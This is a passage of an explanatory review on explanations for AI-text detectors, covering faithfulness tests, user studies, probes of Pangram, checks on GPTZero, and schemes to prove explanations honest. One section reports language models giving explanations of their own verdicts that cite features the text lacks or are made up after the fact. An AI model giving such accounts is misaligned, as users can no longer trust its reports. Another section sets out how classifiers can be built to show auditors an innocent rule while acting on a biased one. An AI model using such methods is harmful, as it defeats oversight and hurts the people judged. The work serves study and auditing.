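- DetectGPT, set up with a very small language model to save time, which was 74% accurate

The pointing game, one of their two tests of faithfulness, mixes random sentences from human and AI texts into one document. The word that the explanation ranks highest should come from an AI sentence if the detector calls the document AI-generated, and from a human sentence if it calls the document human. The test assumes that the detector bases its verdict on the sentences whose source matches that verdict, which is reasonable for an accurate detector but could be wrong for a particular document.

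The other faithfulness test, a deletion test, replaces the ten highest-ranked words with mask tokens and measures how much accuracy the detector loses.

The other three experiments measure stability. Consistency is how well five explanations of the same document agree. Continuity is how well explanations agree after a small edit that leaves the verdict unchanged. Both use a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For contrastivity, a language model writes a new ending for a document, replacing more and more of the original until the verdict flips. Since the beginning is unchanged, the explanation should give the new ending more weight than both the old ending and the shared beginning.

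| Test | Random scores | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.565 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.692 |
| Accuracy lost after masking ten words | 51.2% | 46.9% | 28.3% | 50.4% |
| Consistency | −0.167 | 0.136 | 0.160 | 0.695 |
| Continuity | −0.139 | 0.394 | 0.210 | 0.596 |
| New ending outranks old ending | 0.486 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.799 |
| New ending outranks shared beginning | 0.498 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.774 |

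Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that SHAP was the most faithful of the three methods, and it clearly won the pointing game. But the word it ranked highest came from the wrong kind of sentence in about three of every ten documents. Its lead came from the two trained networks. On DetectGPT, it scored 0.635, barely ahead of LIME at 0.631.

The deletion test supports SHAP much less, because masking ten random words had as large an effect as masking the ten that SHAP ranked highest. This shows that the gaps alone changed many of the verdicts. Without the random baseline, a loss of 50.4% would have looked like strong evidence for SHAP. This is why it matters that GPTZero's test of Deep Scan had no random control.

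*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when the input changes, and the changes must be of a kind the model saw in training. Masking fails the second condition if the detector has never seen mask tokens.

SHAP scored a perfect 1 for consistency on the two trained networks because that version of SHAP follows a fixed procedure and always returns the same answer for the same input, even if that answer is wrong. On DetectGPT, whose own scores vary from run to run, SHAP scored only 0.084. LIME draws a new random sample of altered texts on each run, and its low score means that a teacher who ran it twice on one essay would often see different words in the explanation.

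### What the users learned

The user study tested whether explanations help people predict a detector's verdicts. Its 36 participants were computer science students, most of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw a set of documents with one detector's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on a second set. Each participant then saw explanations for the first set, all from one of the three methods, and predicted the verdicts on the second set again.

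| Method | Correct before explanations | Correct after | "I understand why the detector decided the way it did" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |

The people who saw LIME explanations were the most satisfied with them and rated them highest for showing how the detector works and for being likely to help with the next round of predictions. But they were the only group whose predictions got clearly worse. The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could easily be due to chance.

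The drop in accuracy with LIME was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but the test treats every prediction as independent. If the participants were evenly divided, the predictions came from only 12 people, and anyone who drew a wrong conclusion from LIME's explanations would have applied it to many documents. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, although accuracy fell for all three detectors.

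Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that length may explain part of the result. LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP coloured all of them. A short list is easier to understand, but also easier to turn into a false rule, such as "this detector reacts to the word *however*". The study can't separate length from the other differences between the methods. If length was the cause, the student's report could mislead in the same way, because its four sentences and three phrases are closer to LIME's output than to SHAP's. The team advises against giving untrained users these explanations in their current form.

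Satisfaction ratings remain a common way to evaluate explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports its own survey on image recognition, then warns against such simple questionnaires.

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, used people's expectations to judge 16 explanation methods, which they applied to AI-image detectors they had trained themselves. They asked 100 people to click on the parts of fake images that looked artificial, then ranked the methods by how closely their heat maps matched the clicks. They state that this measures plausibility. They assumed faithfulness, writing that the methods' original publications had "thoroughly established" it.

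The scrambled-weight experiments and one of the study's own results make that hard to accept. For the same detector and images, one large family of methods produced very similar maps, while SHAP and occlusion each highlighted quite different regions. These maps can't all show which regions the detector used. A vendor that chose the method whose maps best matched people's clicks would be choosing the one that best reproduces what users already believe.

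### How far these results apply to current detectors

Both trained networks in the 2024 study are versions of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. The documents had between 50 and 150 words, short enough to fit inside one of Turnitin's windows. Current commercial detectors are larger, have trained on the output of many AI models, and often add windows, sentence scores and remapping before a user sees a result. The study therefore doesn't show that SHAP would come first on them too, or that LIME would do as badly.

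More recent work on open detectors gives SHAP some support. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026) found that SHAP's results were consistent with those of ablation, in which researchers remove a group of features and measure how much worse the detector performs. The features in these detectors are measurements such as how varied a text's vocabulary is, so SHAP had to divide credit for a verdict among a limited number of named quantities, which is easier than dividing it among all the words of an essay.

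Researchers have also used SHAP to find out why detectors make mistakes. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes an AI-written news story about a fictionalised trial that one detector gave a 0.02% chance of being AI. SHAP attributed the error to the story's specific details. This is a useful hypothesis, which could be tested by adding or removing details in other texts and rerunning the detector. The study also reports that 16.95% of human-written Wikipedia texts were wrongly classified as AI-written. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) notes that few studies use explanations to investigate which signals detectors rely on across datasets. Most use them to make a detector seem more transparent or to confirm that it works.

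### What Pangram's network encodes

Vendors can examine their detectors in ways that outsiders can't. In their June 2026 article, Masrour and colleagues looked inside Pangram 3.3.2, a large language model that the company has retrained to classify text. At each layer they examined, the network represents a document as 5,120 numbers. The researchers recorded those numbers and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that calculates a weighted sum:

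$$\text{probe score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_{5120}h_{5120} + b$$

The *h*'s are the numbers the network computes for a document, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If this simple formula can tell human documents from AI ones, the network has separated them by that layer. The probe was 83% accurate after layer 2 and 100% accurate by layer 24, though the latter was on a test set of only about 100 documents. Classifiers that only count words also do fairly well at this task, so the early success isn't surprising.

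A second set of probes predicted which of six families of AI models, such as OpenAI's or Google's, had written a document. The best was right 91% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Pangram had never given this version of the network family labels, so it had picked up the differences while learning to separate AI from human text.

The probes don't show that the detector calls a text AI-generated because it has first recognised, say, Claude's style. In a layer with only two numbers, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, the detector might calculate its verdict from *h*<sub>1</sub> alone, while *h*<sub>2</sub> happened to differ between model families. A probe could then identify the family perfectly from *h*<sub>2</sub>, even though changing *h*<sub>2</sub> inside the network would leave every verdict the same. Only a change of this kind can show whether the verdict uses the information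 a probe finds, and the June article doesn't report one.

Two of its findings suggest that the difference matters. Pangram 3.2 was better than Pangram 3.1 at telling AI from human text, yet it separated the model families less clearly, so a detector can improve while encoding less about them. The second finding concerns humanizers, programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. A probe could tell human, AI and humanized texts apart with 98% accuracy, although some humanized texts are hard for the detector itself to catch. The researchers hypothesise that the network represents these texts as a separate group, and that its last step then forces them inconsistently into "human" or "AI".

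The probes also describe whole documents, so they can't tell the student which of her sentences mattered.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's values for 116 features inside a network with the effect of turning each feature up or down. The correlation for the size of the effect was about 0.26 to 0.28, so SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered. The correlation for direction was close to zero, so SHAP didn't show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a linear probe did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP may do better on the words of an essay than on internal features, but a display that colours some sentences as "AI" and others as "human" has to get the direction right.

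### Explanations written by a language model

A general-purpose language model can both judge whether AI wrote a text and explain its judgement in plain English. *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on this task, including GPT-4o. Three of the researchers judged whether a sample of the explanations were correct. GPT-4o recognised 64 of 100 AI texts, but 13 of those 64 verdicts came with an incorrect explanation. It recognised 78 of 100 human texts, and 37 of those 78 verdicts came with an incorrect explanation. When its verdict was wrong, 48 of its 58 explanations were incorrect.

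One model's explanation cited "the book were interesting" as a sign of AI, on the grounds that machines typically make such mistakes. This is a bad reason, because people make them more often than language models do. But the model may still have based its verdict on the mistake, in which case the explanation was faithful. The judges assessed only whether each explanation was good evidence of who wrote the text.

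Some explanations cited features that the text didn't have, such as repetition. In the three models analysed, these made up 2% to 6% of the bad explanations for correct verdicts and 10% to 19% of the bad explanations for wrong verdicts.

The prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation second. A language model generates text in order, so the classifier had already output "human" or "AI" before it began to explain. The explanation therefore couldn't have influenced the verdict, although both may reflect the same processing of the text. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning can affect the answer.

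Newer models are far more accurate. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, repeated the experiment with 15 models. The eight from 2026 averaged 93.7% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 99.2%. The team didn't find the general advantage that Ji and colleagues had reported for models judging their own writing.

The researchers also counted which cues the models cited. Mixtral, a 2024 model, mentioned coherence or transitions in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly called a text AI-generated, and in 85.6% when it mistook an AI text for human. Because it cited these cues about equally often for both verdicts, they are unlikely to have decided between them. The count is crude because it is based only on certain words, so "coherent" and "lacks coherence" would be counted alike. But the researchers also found direct contradictions.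 One version of the model DeepSeek took a text's detail and coherence as evidence of a human author, while a later version took its smooth transitions and even tone as evidence of AI.

Two models might really use the same cue in opposite ways, so this doesn't prove that either explanation was false. Checking would require changing the cue and asking the model again, as Desai and colleagues did with the years in dated documents. Yuan and colleagues caution that the explanations may be justifications made up after the fact.

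Another approach gives the language model the attributions and asks it only to put them into words. In *NotAI.AI*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) built an open detector that works this way. It feeds 22 measurements, such as average word length, into an XGBoost classifier. SHAP calculates how much each measurement contributed to the score, and a language model describes the largest contributions in a short paragraph.

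Two other language models checked 500 of these paragraphs and rated 98.6% and 94.5% of them faithful, meaning that the paragraph correctly reported the numbers the writing model had received. These ratings don't measure how well SHAP's numbers described the classifier. The two checkers agreed on 93.8% of the paragraphs, but with pass rates this high they would have agreed on about 93% by chance. They rarely rated the same paragraph unfaithful.

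Putting attributions into words introduces some errors. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) compared a language model's statements about attribution data with the data itself. The data supported 59 of 68 statements about saliency and 66 of 75 about occlusion, so about one statement in eight failed the check. Any errors in the attributions themselves would be additional.

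NotAI.AI lets users select a measurement and see the score with its contribution subtracted. For example, a text might score 0.87, which is about 1.9 on the logarithmic scale the classifier uses to add up contributions. If short words contributed 1.2 of that (an invented figure), subtracting their contribution leaves 0.7, which converts back to a score of 0.67. But the software hasn't rerun the classifier on a text with longer words, and the real score for such a text could be quite different. Unusually, the interface displays a warning about this next to the adjusted score.

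On average, the second most influential of the 22 measurements is another neural detector's score. When that score is the main reason for a verdict, the paragraph can be accurate, but the user learns only that a different network also rated the text as AI-like. Explaining that network's score would require attributions for its verdict too.

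## Explanations designed to mislead, and whether anyone notices

The explanations in the last section went wrong by accident. A company could also mislead people on purpose, and since 2019 researchers have been studying how hard that would be by building dishonest systems themselves, mostly from public data on loans, income and crime. Their work shows only what is possible, and is not evidence that GPTZero, Turnitin, Pangram or any other detector vendor does this.

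The vendor writes the report, so the easiest way to mislead would be to leave something out. More surprisingly, a classifier designed to mislead can go undetected even when an outsider runs the explanation method.

### Fooling LIME and SHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that has to let regulators query its classifier. The regulators run LIME or SHAP, whose altered copies of each case look unnatural enough that a program can learn to recognise them. The team built a classifier *e* out of a biased rule *f*, an innocent rule ψ, and a filter that chooses between them:

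$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered} \end{cases}$$

Real people get the biased verdict, while LIME and SHAP mostly measure the innocent rule.

A hypothetical detector shows how this could work on text. A student's essay contains the phrase "plays a crucial role" and a missing article, an error typical of second-language writers. The detector flags an intact text for errors of that kind, but if words are obviously missing, it flags the text for the phrase instead.

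| Copy of the essay | What the detector looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Errors | 1 |
| Words around the error cut out | Phrase | 1 |
| Phrase cut out | Phrase | 0 |
| Both cut out | Phrase | 0 |

LIME can match these four scores exactly by giving the phrase a coefficient of 1 and the error a coefficient of 0. This explanation is false, because if the student adds the missing article and changes nothing else, the text has no gaps and her score drops to 0.

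Slack and colleagues tried the attack on three datasets: COMPAS (6,172 defendants in Florida), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). The biased rule used only race in the first two and only gender in the third. In the main test, the innocent rule used a single harmless feature. The table gives the share of new cases in which the attack moved race or gender out of first place in the explanation, and how often the finished classifier still gave the biased rule's verdict.

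| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same verdict as biased rule (LIME attack) | Same verdict as biased rule (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

The attack on LIME left the company's verdicts on real cases unchanged. The attack on SHAP changed some of them, because the filter mistook some real cases for altered ones and gave them the innocent verdict. The attack depends on knowing which method the regulators will use. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

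These datasets are tables of facts about people or places, not essays. The attack may well be easier on text if the examiner deletes single words, because a result like "Education in society" is obviously missing words. It should be harder if the examiner deletes whole sentences or rewrites them in normal prose.

### Choosing a flattering surrogate

A company can also leave its classifier unchanged and explain it selectively. Many simple models may imitate the classifier about equally well, and the company can publish the one that makes the classifier look best. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and defines it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values.

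They wrote a program that searches through lists of if-then rules for those that make this total small:

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the list and the classifier give different verdicts. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get a particular verdict. *K* is the number of rules in the list, β sets how much unfairness counts, and λ sets how much length counts. Raising β gives lists that look fairer but agree with the classifier less often.

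On US census data, the classifier that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The rule list the team picked had a gap of 5.8 points and agreed with the classifier on 90.8% of cases. On data about reoffending, the classifier had a gap of 17 points by race. The chosen list had a gap of 8 points, but agreed with the classifier on only 74.8% of cases. An auditor ought to reject an explanation that gets a quarter of the verdicts wrong. The census list would be harder to object to, because nobody expects a short list of rules to match a complex classifier perfectly.

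An explanation of one person's verdict is even easier to fake, since it only has to match that verdict. The team took 2,634 women whom the census classifier had turned down and whose neighbours in the data showed a gap between men and women. For each woman, the program found a rule list that gave her the same verdict and showed no gap among similar people.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that flattering surrogates also worked for people whom the search hadn't included and carried over to other classifiers. They expect this to make fairwashing hard to detect. They suggest that an auditor calculate the range of unfairness among all surrogates that imitate the classifier well. If the range is wide, one fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the classifier is fair.

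An explanation can mislead without being false. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, and not mention that she would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. Both statements may be true, but only the second would help her challenge the decision.

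### One verdict and one reason

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote classifier to a club bouncer who turns a man away because of his skin colour but blames the man's white shoes. The man can confirm that he is wearing white shoes and was turned away, but he can't check whether the bouncer lets in other people with white shoes.

They prove that nobody can detect the lie from one verdict and one reason. Among the rules that ignore skin colour, each one that would admit this man has an opposite that would turn him away. Half of these rules therefore give the bouncer's verdict, and he can quote any of them. The proof holds even if his reasons are always complete and consistent with his decision.

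If a bouncer says he turned a man away for wearing white shoes but lets in another man wearing them, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases with the same permitted features and opposite verdicts an incoherent pair. If a classifier uses a forbidden feature, at least one such pair must exist.

The invented detector from earlier, now without the filter, is an example. It flags texts only for second-language errors, but its report gives a phrase as the reason.

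| Essay | "plays a crucial role" | Errors | Verdict | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | AI | "plays a crucial role" |
| Phrase removed | No | Yes | AI | Some other phrase |
| Errors corrected | Yes | No | Human | None |

The student would probably start by removing the phrase the report points to. The verdict would stay the same, but the vendor could answer that the essay contained other AI phrases. To rule that out, she has to keep the phrase and change something else. If she corrects the errors, she'll have two essays with the same phrases and opposite verdicts, so the phrase wasn't enough for an AI verdict.

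This works because the stated reason was a rule. Real detector reports are harder to disprove because their claims are usually weaker and vaguer, such as that a phrase is common in AI text or that a sentence had an influence. An incoherent pair would show that something else mattered too, which the vendor never denied.

The student also has to guess what to change. To estimate the cost of searching blindly, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They replaced an applicant's values with those of another real applicant and counted how often the verdict changed. It changed in 4.25% of cases when they replaced all four, and in 0.27% when they replaced only sex and marital status. If each pair has a probability *p* of exposing the hidden feature, then *n* pairs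 all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

They report that a user would need 160 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a change in all four features, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. By this formula, those numbers give 99.9% confidence. About 107 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. That is still a lot for one person, and a company can limit how many queries it accepts. Random values exposed the networks more often, in 8.09% of cases, but they produce odd-looking applicants that the company might notice.

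A student who suspects her grammar is the problem needs far fewer queries, because she can correct it and resubmit the essay. If the verdict doesn't change, she has ruled out only grammar, and only for that essay.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that most research on explanations assumes everyone involved wants the same thing. An engineer looking for a bug has no reason to mislead herself, but a bank whose rejected customer may sue has a strong incentive to choose an explanation the customer can't use against it.

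The bank can do this without breaking any rules, because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, the type of classifier and often the data the method compares each case with. On German Credit, the team found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In a small example with two groups of people, changing the comparison data moved nearly all of SHAP's attribution from one feature to another. Since no single explanation is the correct one, an outsider can't prove that the bank picked the wrong one, even with access to its code.

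A detector vendor's incentives are more mixed. It sells to the school, not to the student, but a scandal over false accusations would hurt it. Bordt and colleagues point out that people have more reason to give honest explanations in a long relationship, if the other side can test them. A school that renews its contract every year has that kind of relationship with the vendor, but a student sees only one report, when she is already disputing the verdict.

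Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. That advice goes a little too far for essays, because nobody can test every combination of sentences. Even a biased explanation can be a reasonable place to start, but the examiner should also change parts of the essay that the explanation didn't highlight.

### What readers notice

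Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether misleading explanations affect people's trust in a classifier. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite. They showed each of 41 of the students either its actual rules or one of three explanations, and asked if they would trust it enough to deploy it.

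| What the students saw | Agreement with the classifier | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between the first and last rows is too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

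The last explanation could leave out race and gender and still match 98.2% of the verdicts because other facts about a defendant correlate with both.

The law students judged the classifier largely by whether the features they saw were the ones they thought it should use. A teacher may judge a detector's report the same way, trusting a list of AI phrases because it matches what she already considers signs of ChatGPT.

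Six more students could question the classifier interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the bouncer argument, since these students could compare cases.

For *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2022), Schneider, Meske and Vlachos recruited 200 people online and showed them film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative. Each person saw 25 verdicts with explanations and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each verdict was correct. Some verdicts were the network's own. The researchers had reversed the others and attached explanations that supported the reversed verdicts.

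Removing people who answered too fast or gave the same answer every time left 140 participants. The average rating was 3.74 for the real verdicts and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny, so people hardly noticed that the verdicts were wrong.

The experiment had no group that saw verdicts without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations fooled the participants. Some may have agreed with whatever was on the screen. The experiment also tested false verdicts with matching reasons, whereas the student is worried about a false reason, possibly attached to a correct verdict. That should be harder to notice because the reader can't check the reason against the text.

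Schneider and colleagues also trained neural networks to detect manipulated explanations. The networks were given the text, the verdict and the number that the explanation assigned to each word. The researchers manipulated some explanations by setting the numbers for certain words to zero, and others by adding random noise. When the manipulation was very slight, the networks were rarely more than 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy passed 90% once the manipulation was strong enough, and the researchers summarize it as over 80% for seemingly minor manipulations. But the networks were trained on examples labelled as honest or deceptive, and nobody outside a vendor has such examples for a commercial detector.

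The researchers also tried a method that needs no such labels. They trained 35 networks to imitate the classifier, then checked whether the classifier's explanations differed from the networks' explanations more than the networks' explanations differed from one another. This caught strong manipulation and even some small omissions. It worked less well when the 35 networks had very different designs, so an outsider would need a good idea of how the vendor built its detector.

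More recent studies of people come from related tasks. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged tutors' responses with help from an AI. When the AI gave written reasons, people were more likely to accept its suggestions, whether they were right or wrong. Novices were more inclined to trust it than experts. Similarly, Schoenegger and colleagues' participants felt they understood a detector best after seeing the explanations that made their predictions worse.

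*ExaGPT* (2025) is closer to the teacher's situation. It describes a detector that shows similar passages from other texts as evidence, and people judge from those passages whether the verdict is correct. This is a useful test of whether readers can catch the detector's mistakes, but a reader who spots a wrong verdict hasn't necessarily learned what caused it.

Surveys like *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools* (2025) cover how much teachers trust detectors in general but don't test how they read a particular report. Interviews give some idea of how reports fit into their work. In *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators said they relied on intuition to spot AI use and three said they used detectors, with one person in both groups. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026) quotes an instructor who had used two detectors but wrote that "the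 cheating jumps off the page even without the detector".

Teachers who rely on their own judgement are less likely to be misled by a false report. But a teacher who already suspects the student has little reason to check highlights that support her suspicion. A false explanation may then cause harm later, when she presents it to the student or a committee as the reason for the verdict.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) argues that detectors suffer from a "crisis of trust" because most give only a score. When a detector flags the US Constitution, users might be more forgiving if it explained that it recognised the text. This is probably true, but users would be just as forgiving if the explanation were made up.

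### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography can rule out some of these tricks without making the company publish its detector. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that hides the model's weights but breaks if the company later changes them. With each verdict, the company sends a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it.

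A dishonest company could also exploit LIME's random sampling by rerunning the method until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, the company commits to one random number in advance and the customer supplies another. The software combines the two to choose the altered copies, so neither side controls them. The company can also commit to LIME's settings in advance, which would stop it from changing them for a particular customer.

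With standard LIME, the company needed at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof for a neural network, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. But these networks had two layers of 16 units each, and the data had at most 23 features. Even the open detectors in the last section are far larger. Each explanation also requires proofs of the model's verdicts on all the altered copies, and this experiment used 300.

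Proofs for a single output already exist for much larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of the language model DeepSeek-V3 that generates a proof that its output came from the committed weights. A vendor could use such a proof to show that it scored the student's essay with the same detector as everyone else's, but not to show why the score was high.

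Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof doesn't stop a company from training a model to give biased verdicts and harmless explanations, then committing to that model. The invented detector that switches rules when words are missing would pass, because LIME would give the phrase a coefficient of 1 and the proof would correctly confirm it. The proof also can't make LIME more faithful. It wouldn't help with a phrase list either, because the list doesn't come from the detector's weights.

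Yadav and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a proof of training. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that a company carried out each training step on the data and weights it had committed to. Such a proof would stop a company from secretly adding a training goal that rewards harmless explanations, but not from choosing misleading data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues used forged training data to build a model that could be proved over 99% accurate on an audit set the company had seen beforehand, but was less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. An auditor would therefore have to test a detector on essays that the vendor had not seen when it committed to the model.

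## Testing a commercial text detector from outside

The information a detector shows beside a verdict can have little to do with the verdict, even if the vendor is honest. Outsiders can check for this without the vendor's help, and two published studies have tried to do so with GPTZero. One used six numbers that GPTZero displayed with each verdict, and the other used its AI Vocabulary list.

### Predicting verdicts from six numbers

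The six numbers were readability, the percentage of SAT words (advanced vocabulary like that in the US college entrance exam), simplicity, perplexity, burstiness and average sentence length. GPTZero didn't explain how they affected the verdict. It rated one ChatGPT text about sweating and colds "Medium" on all six and classified it as "AI".

In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2024) trained four simple surrogate models to predict GPTZero's verdicts from these numbers. A prediction counted as correct if it matched GPTZero's verdict, whether or not that verdict was right. The team trained the models on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. The table shows each model's accuracy and how heavily it weighted four of the metrics.

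| Model | Readability | Simplicity | Perplexity | Burstiness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3.09 | 1.82 | −2.52 | 0.04 | 75.76% |
| Support vector classifier | 2.64 | 2.68 | −2.19 | 0.05 | 77.27% |
| Perceptron | 4.11 | 8.15 | −4.44 | 0.42 | 78.79% |
| Decision tree | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 75.76% |

Ji and colleagues concluded that perplexity and readability influenced GPTZero's verdicts most. Because no model reached 80%, they also concluded that GPTZero used either more complex calculations or additional features that it didn't disclose.

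The paper doesn't report how many of the verdicts were "AI", so it is hard to say how weak these accuracies are. The team had 400 AI texts and 100 human ones from its earlier experiments. If it used them all, the paper's error rates imply that GPTZero called about 78% of them AI, and a model that ignored the six numbers and always answered "AI" would have done as well as the ones in the table. If the team used equal numbers of human and AI texts, that model would have matched only about half the verdicts, and the six numbers were fairly informative.

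The test set also seems to have been small. The four accuracies exactly match 50, 51, 52 and 50 correct answers out of 66, so there were probably 66 test texts, or some multiple of 66. With 66 texts, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and the best and worst models differ by two correct answers.

The weights don't clearly support the ranking either. Simplicity has the largest weight in two of the four models. A weight also depends on the units of the number it multiplies, and the paper doesn't mention putting the six metrics on a common scale. The models that use weighted sums also give perplexity and readability opposite signs, even though the paper reports that texts human annotators judged to be human scored higher on both than those they judged to be AI. This can happen when metrics overlap. For example, long sentences make a text less readable, so once a model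 has a weight for sentence length, the weight for readability reflects only what readability adds beyond sentence length.

Low accuracy alone can't show whether GPTZero used undisclosed features or combined the same six numbers in a way too complicated for simple models to learn from a few hundred texts.

The paper's best evidence is a comparison of just two texts, both written by AI. GPTZero classified them as human on 1 December 2023 and as AI on 1 May 2024, but the six numbers presented as the explanation for its verdict were the same on both dates. Between those dates, on 17 January 2024, GPTZero had replaced its model with one that has three classes, "human", "AI" and "mixed". The new model could in principle have used the same six numbers with different weights, but a user couldn't tell from the numbers that anything had changed.

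### How an unused number can predict a verdict

GPTZero later said that its detector had stopped using perplexity in autumn 2023, before either of those dates. Perplexity could still have predicted the verdicts, because both are related to whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

Take 100 AI texts and 100 human texts (all the numbers here are invented). Perplexity is low in 80 of the AI texts and in 20 of the human ones. A detector that never calculates perplexity flags 97% of the AI texts and 3% of the human ones, and within each group its mistakes have nothing to do with perplexity. Among the 100 texts with low perplexity, it flags on average

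$$80 \times 0.97 + 20 \times 0.03 = 78.2$$

By the same arithmetic, the detector labels 78.2 of the 100 high-perplexity texts as human. So the rule "low perplexity means an AI verdict" matches the detector's verdicts 78% of the time, about as well as the four models matched GPTZero. But changing only a text's perplexity would not change the verdict.

The network may instead have learned to respond to predictable wording, but a surrogate that only predicts verdicts can't distinguish this from the invented case. It would help to check whether AI texts with low perplexity get higher scores than other AI texts, since in the invented case they wouldn't. Even if they do, the cause could be something that accompanies low perplexity, such as a formal tone, so eventually somebody has to change the text and run the detector again.

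### How well AI Vocabulary identifies AI essays

In *Can GPTZero's AI Vocabulary Distinguish Between LLM-Generated and Student-Written Essays?*, Schmalz and Tack (2025) tested the phrase list instead. GPTZero published three different lists between October 2024 and March 2025, with 245 distinct words and phrases in all. Schmalz and Tack looked for them in 3,000 essays written for the same assignments, 1,000 each by students, ChatGPT and Claude.

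They used Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each listed term as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the pieces together:

$$P(c \mid w_1,\dots,w_n) \propto P(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i \mid c)$$

Here *c* is "AI" or "student", and each *w<sub>i</sub>* records whether the essay contains term *i*. (Other versions counted how often each term occurred and did no better with the combined list.) For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on every word in the essays. These are the accuracies for the versions that recorded only presence or absence:

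| AI essays in the test | January 2025 list | All 245 terms | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.544 | 0.755 | 0.929 |
| Claude | 0.503 | 0.522 | 0.889 |
| Both | 0.363 | 0.532 | 0.871 |

Guessing would give 0.5 in the first two rows, so the list was nearly useless on Claude's essays and moderately useful on ChatGPT's. The 0.363 is below 0.5 because that set had twice as many AI essays as student ones, and the classifier called almost everything human, finding only 4.6% of the AI essays.

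With all 245 terms, the classifier caught 588 of the 1,000 ChatGPT essays. The precision that Schmalz and Tack report implies that it also flagged about 79 of the 1,000 student essays. A teacher who relied on the list this way would falsely accuse roughly one honest student in 13.

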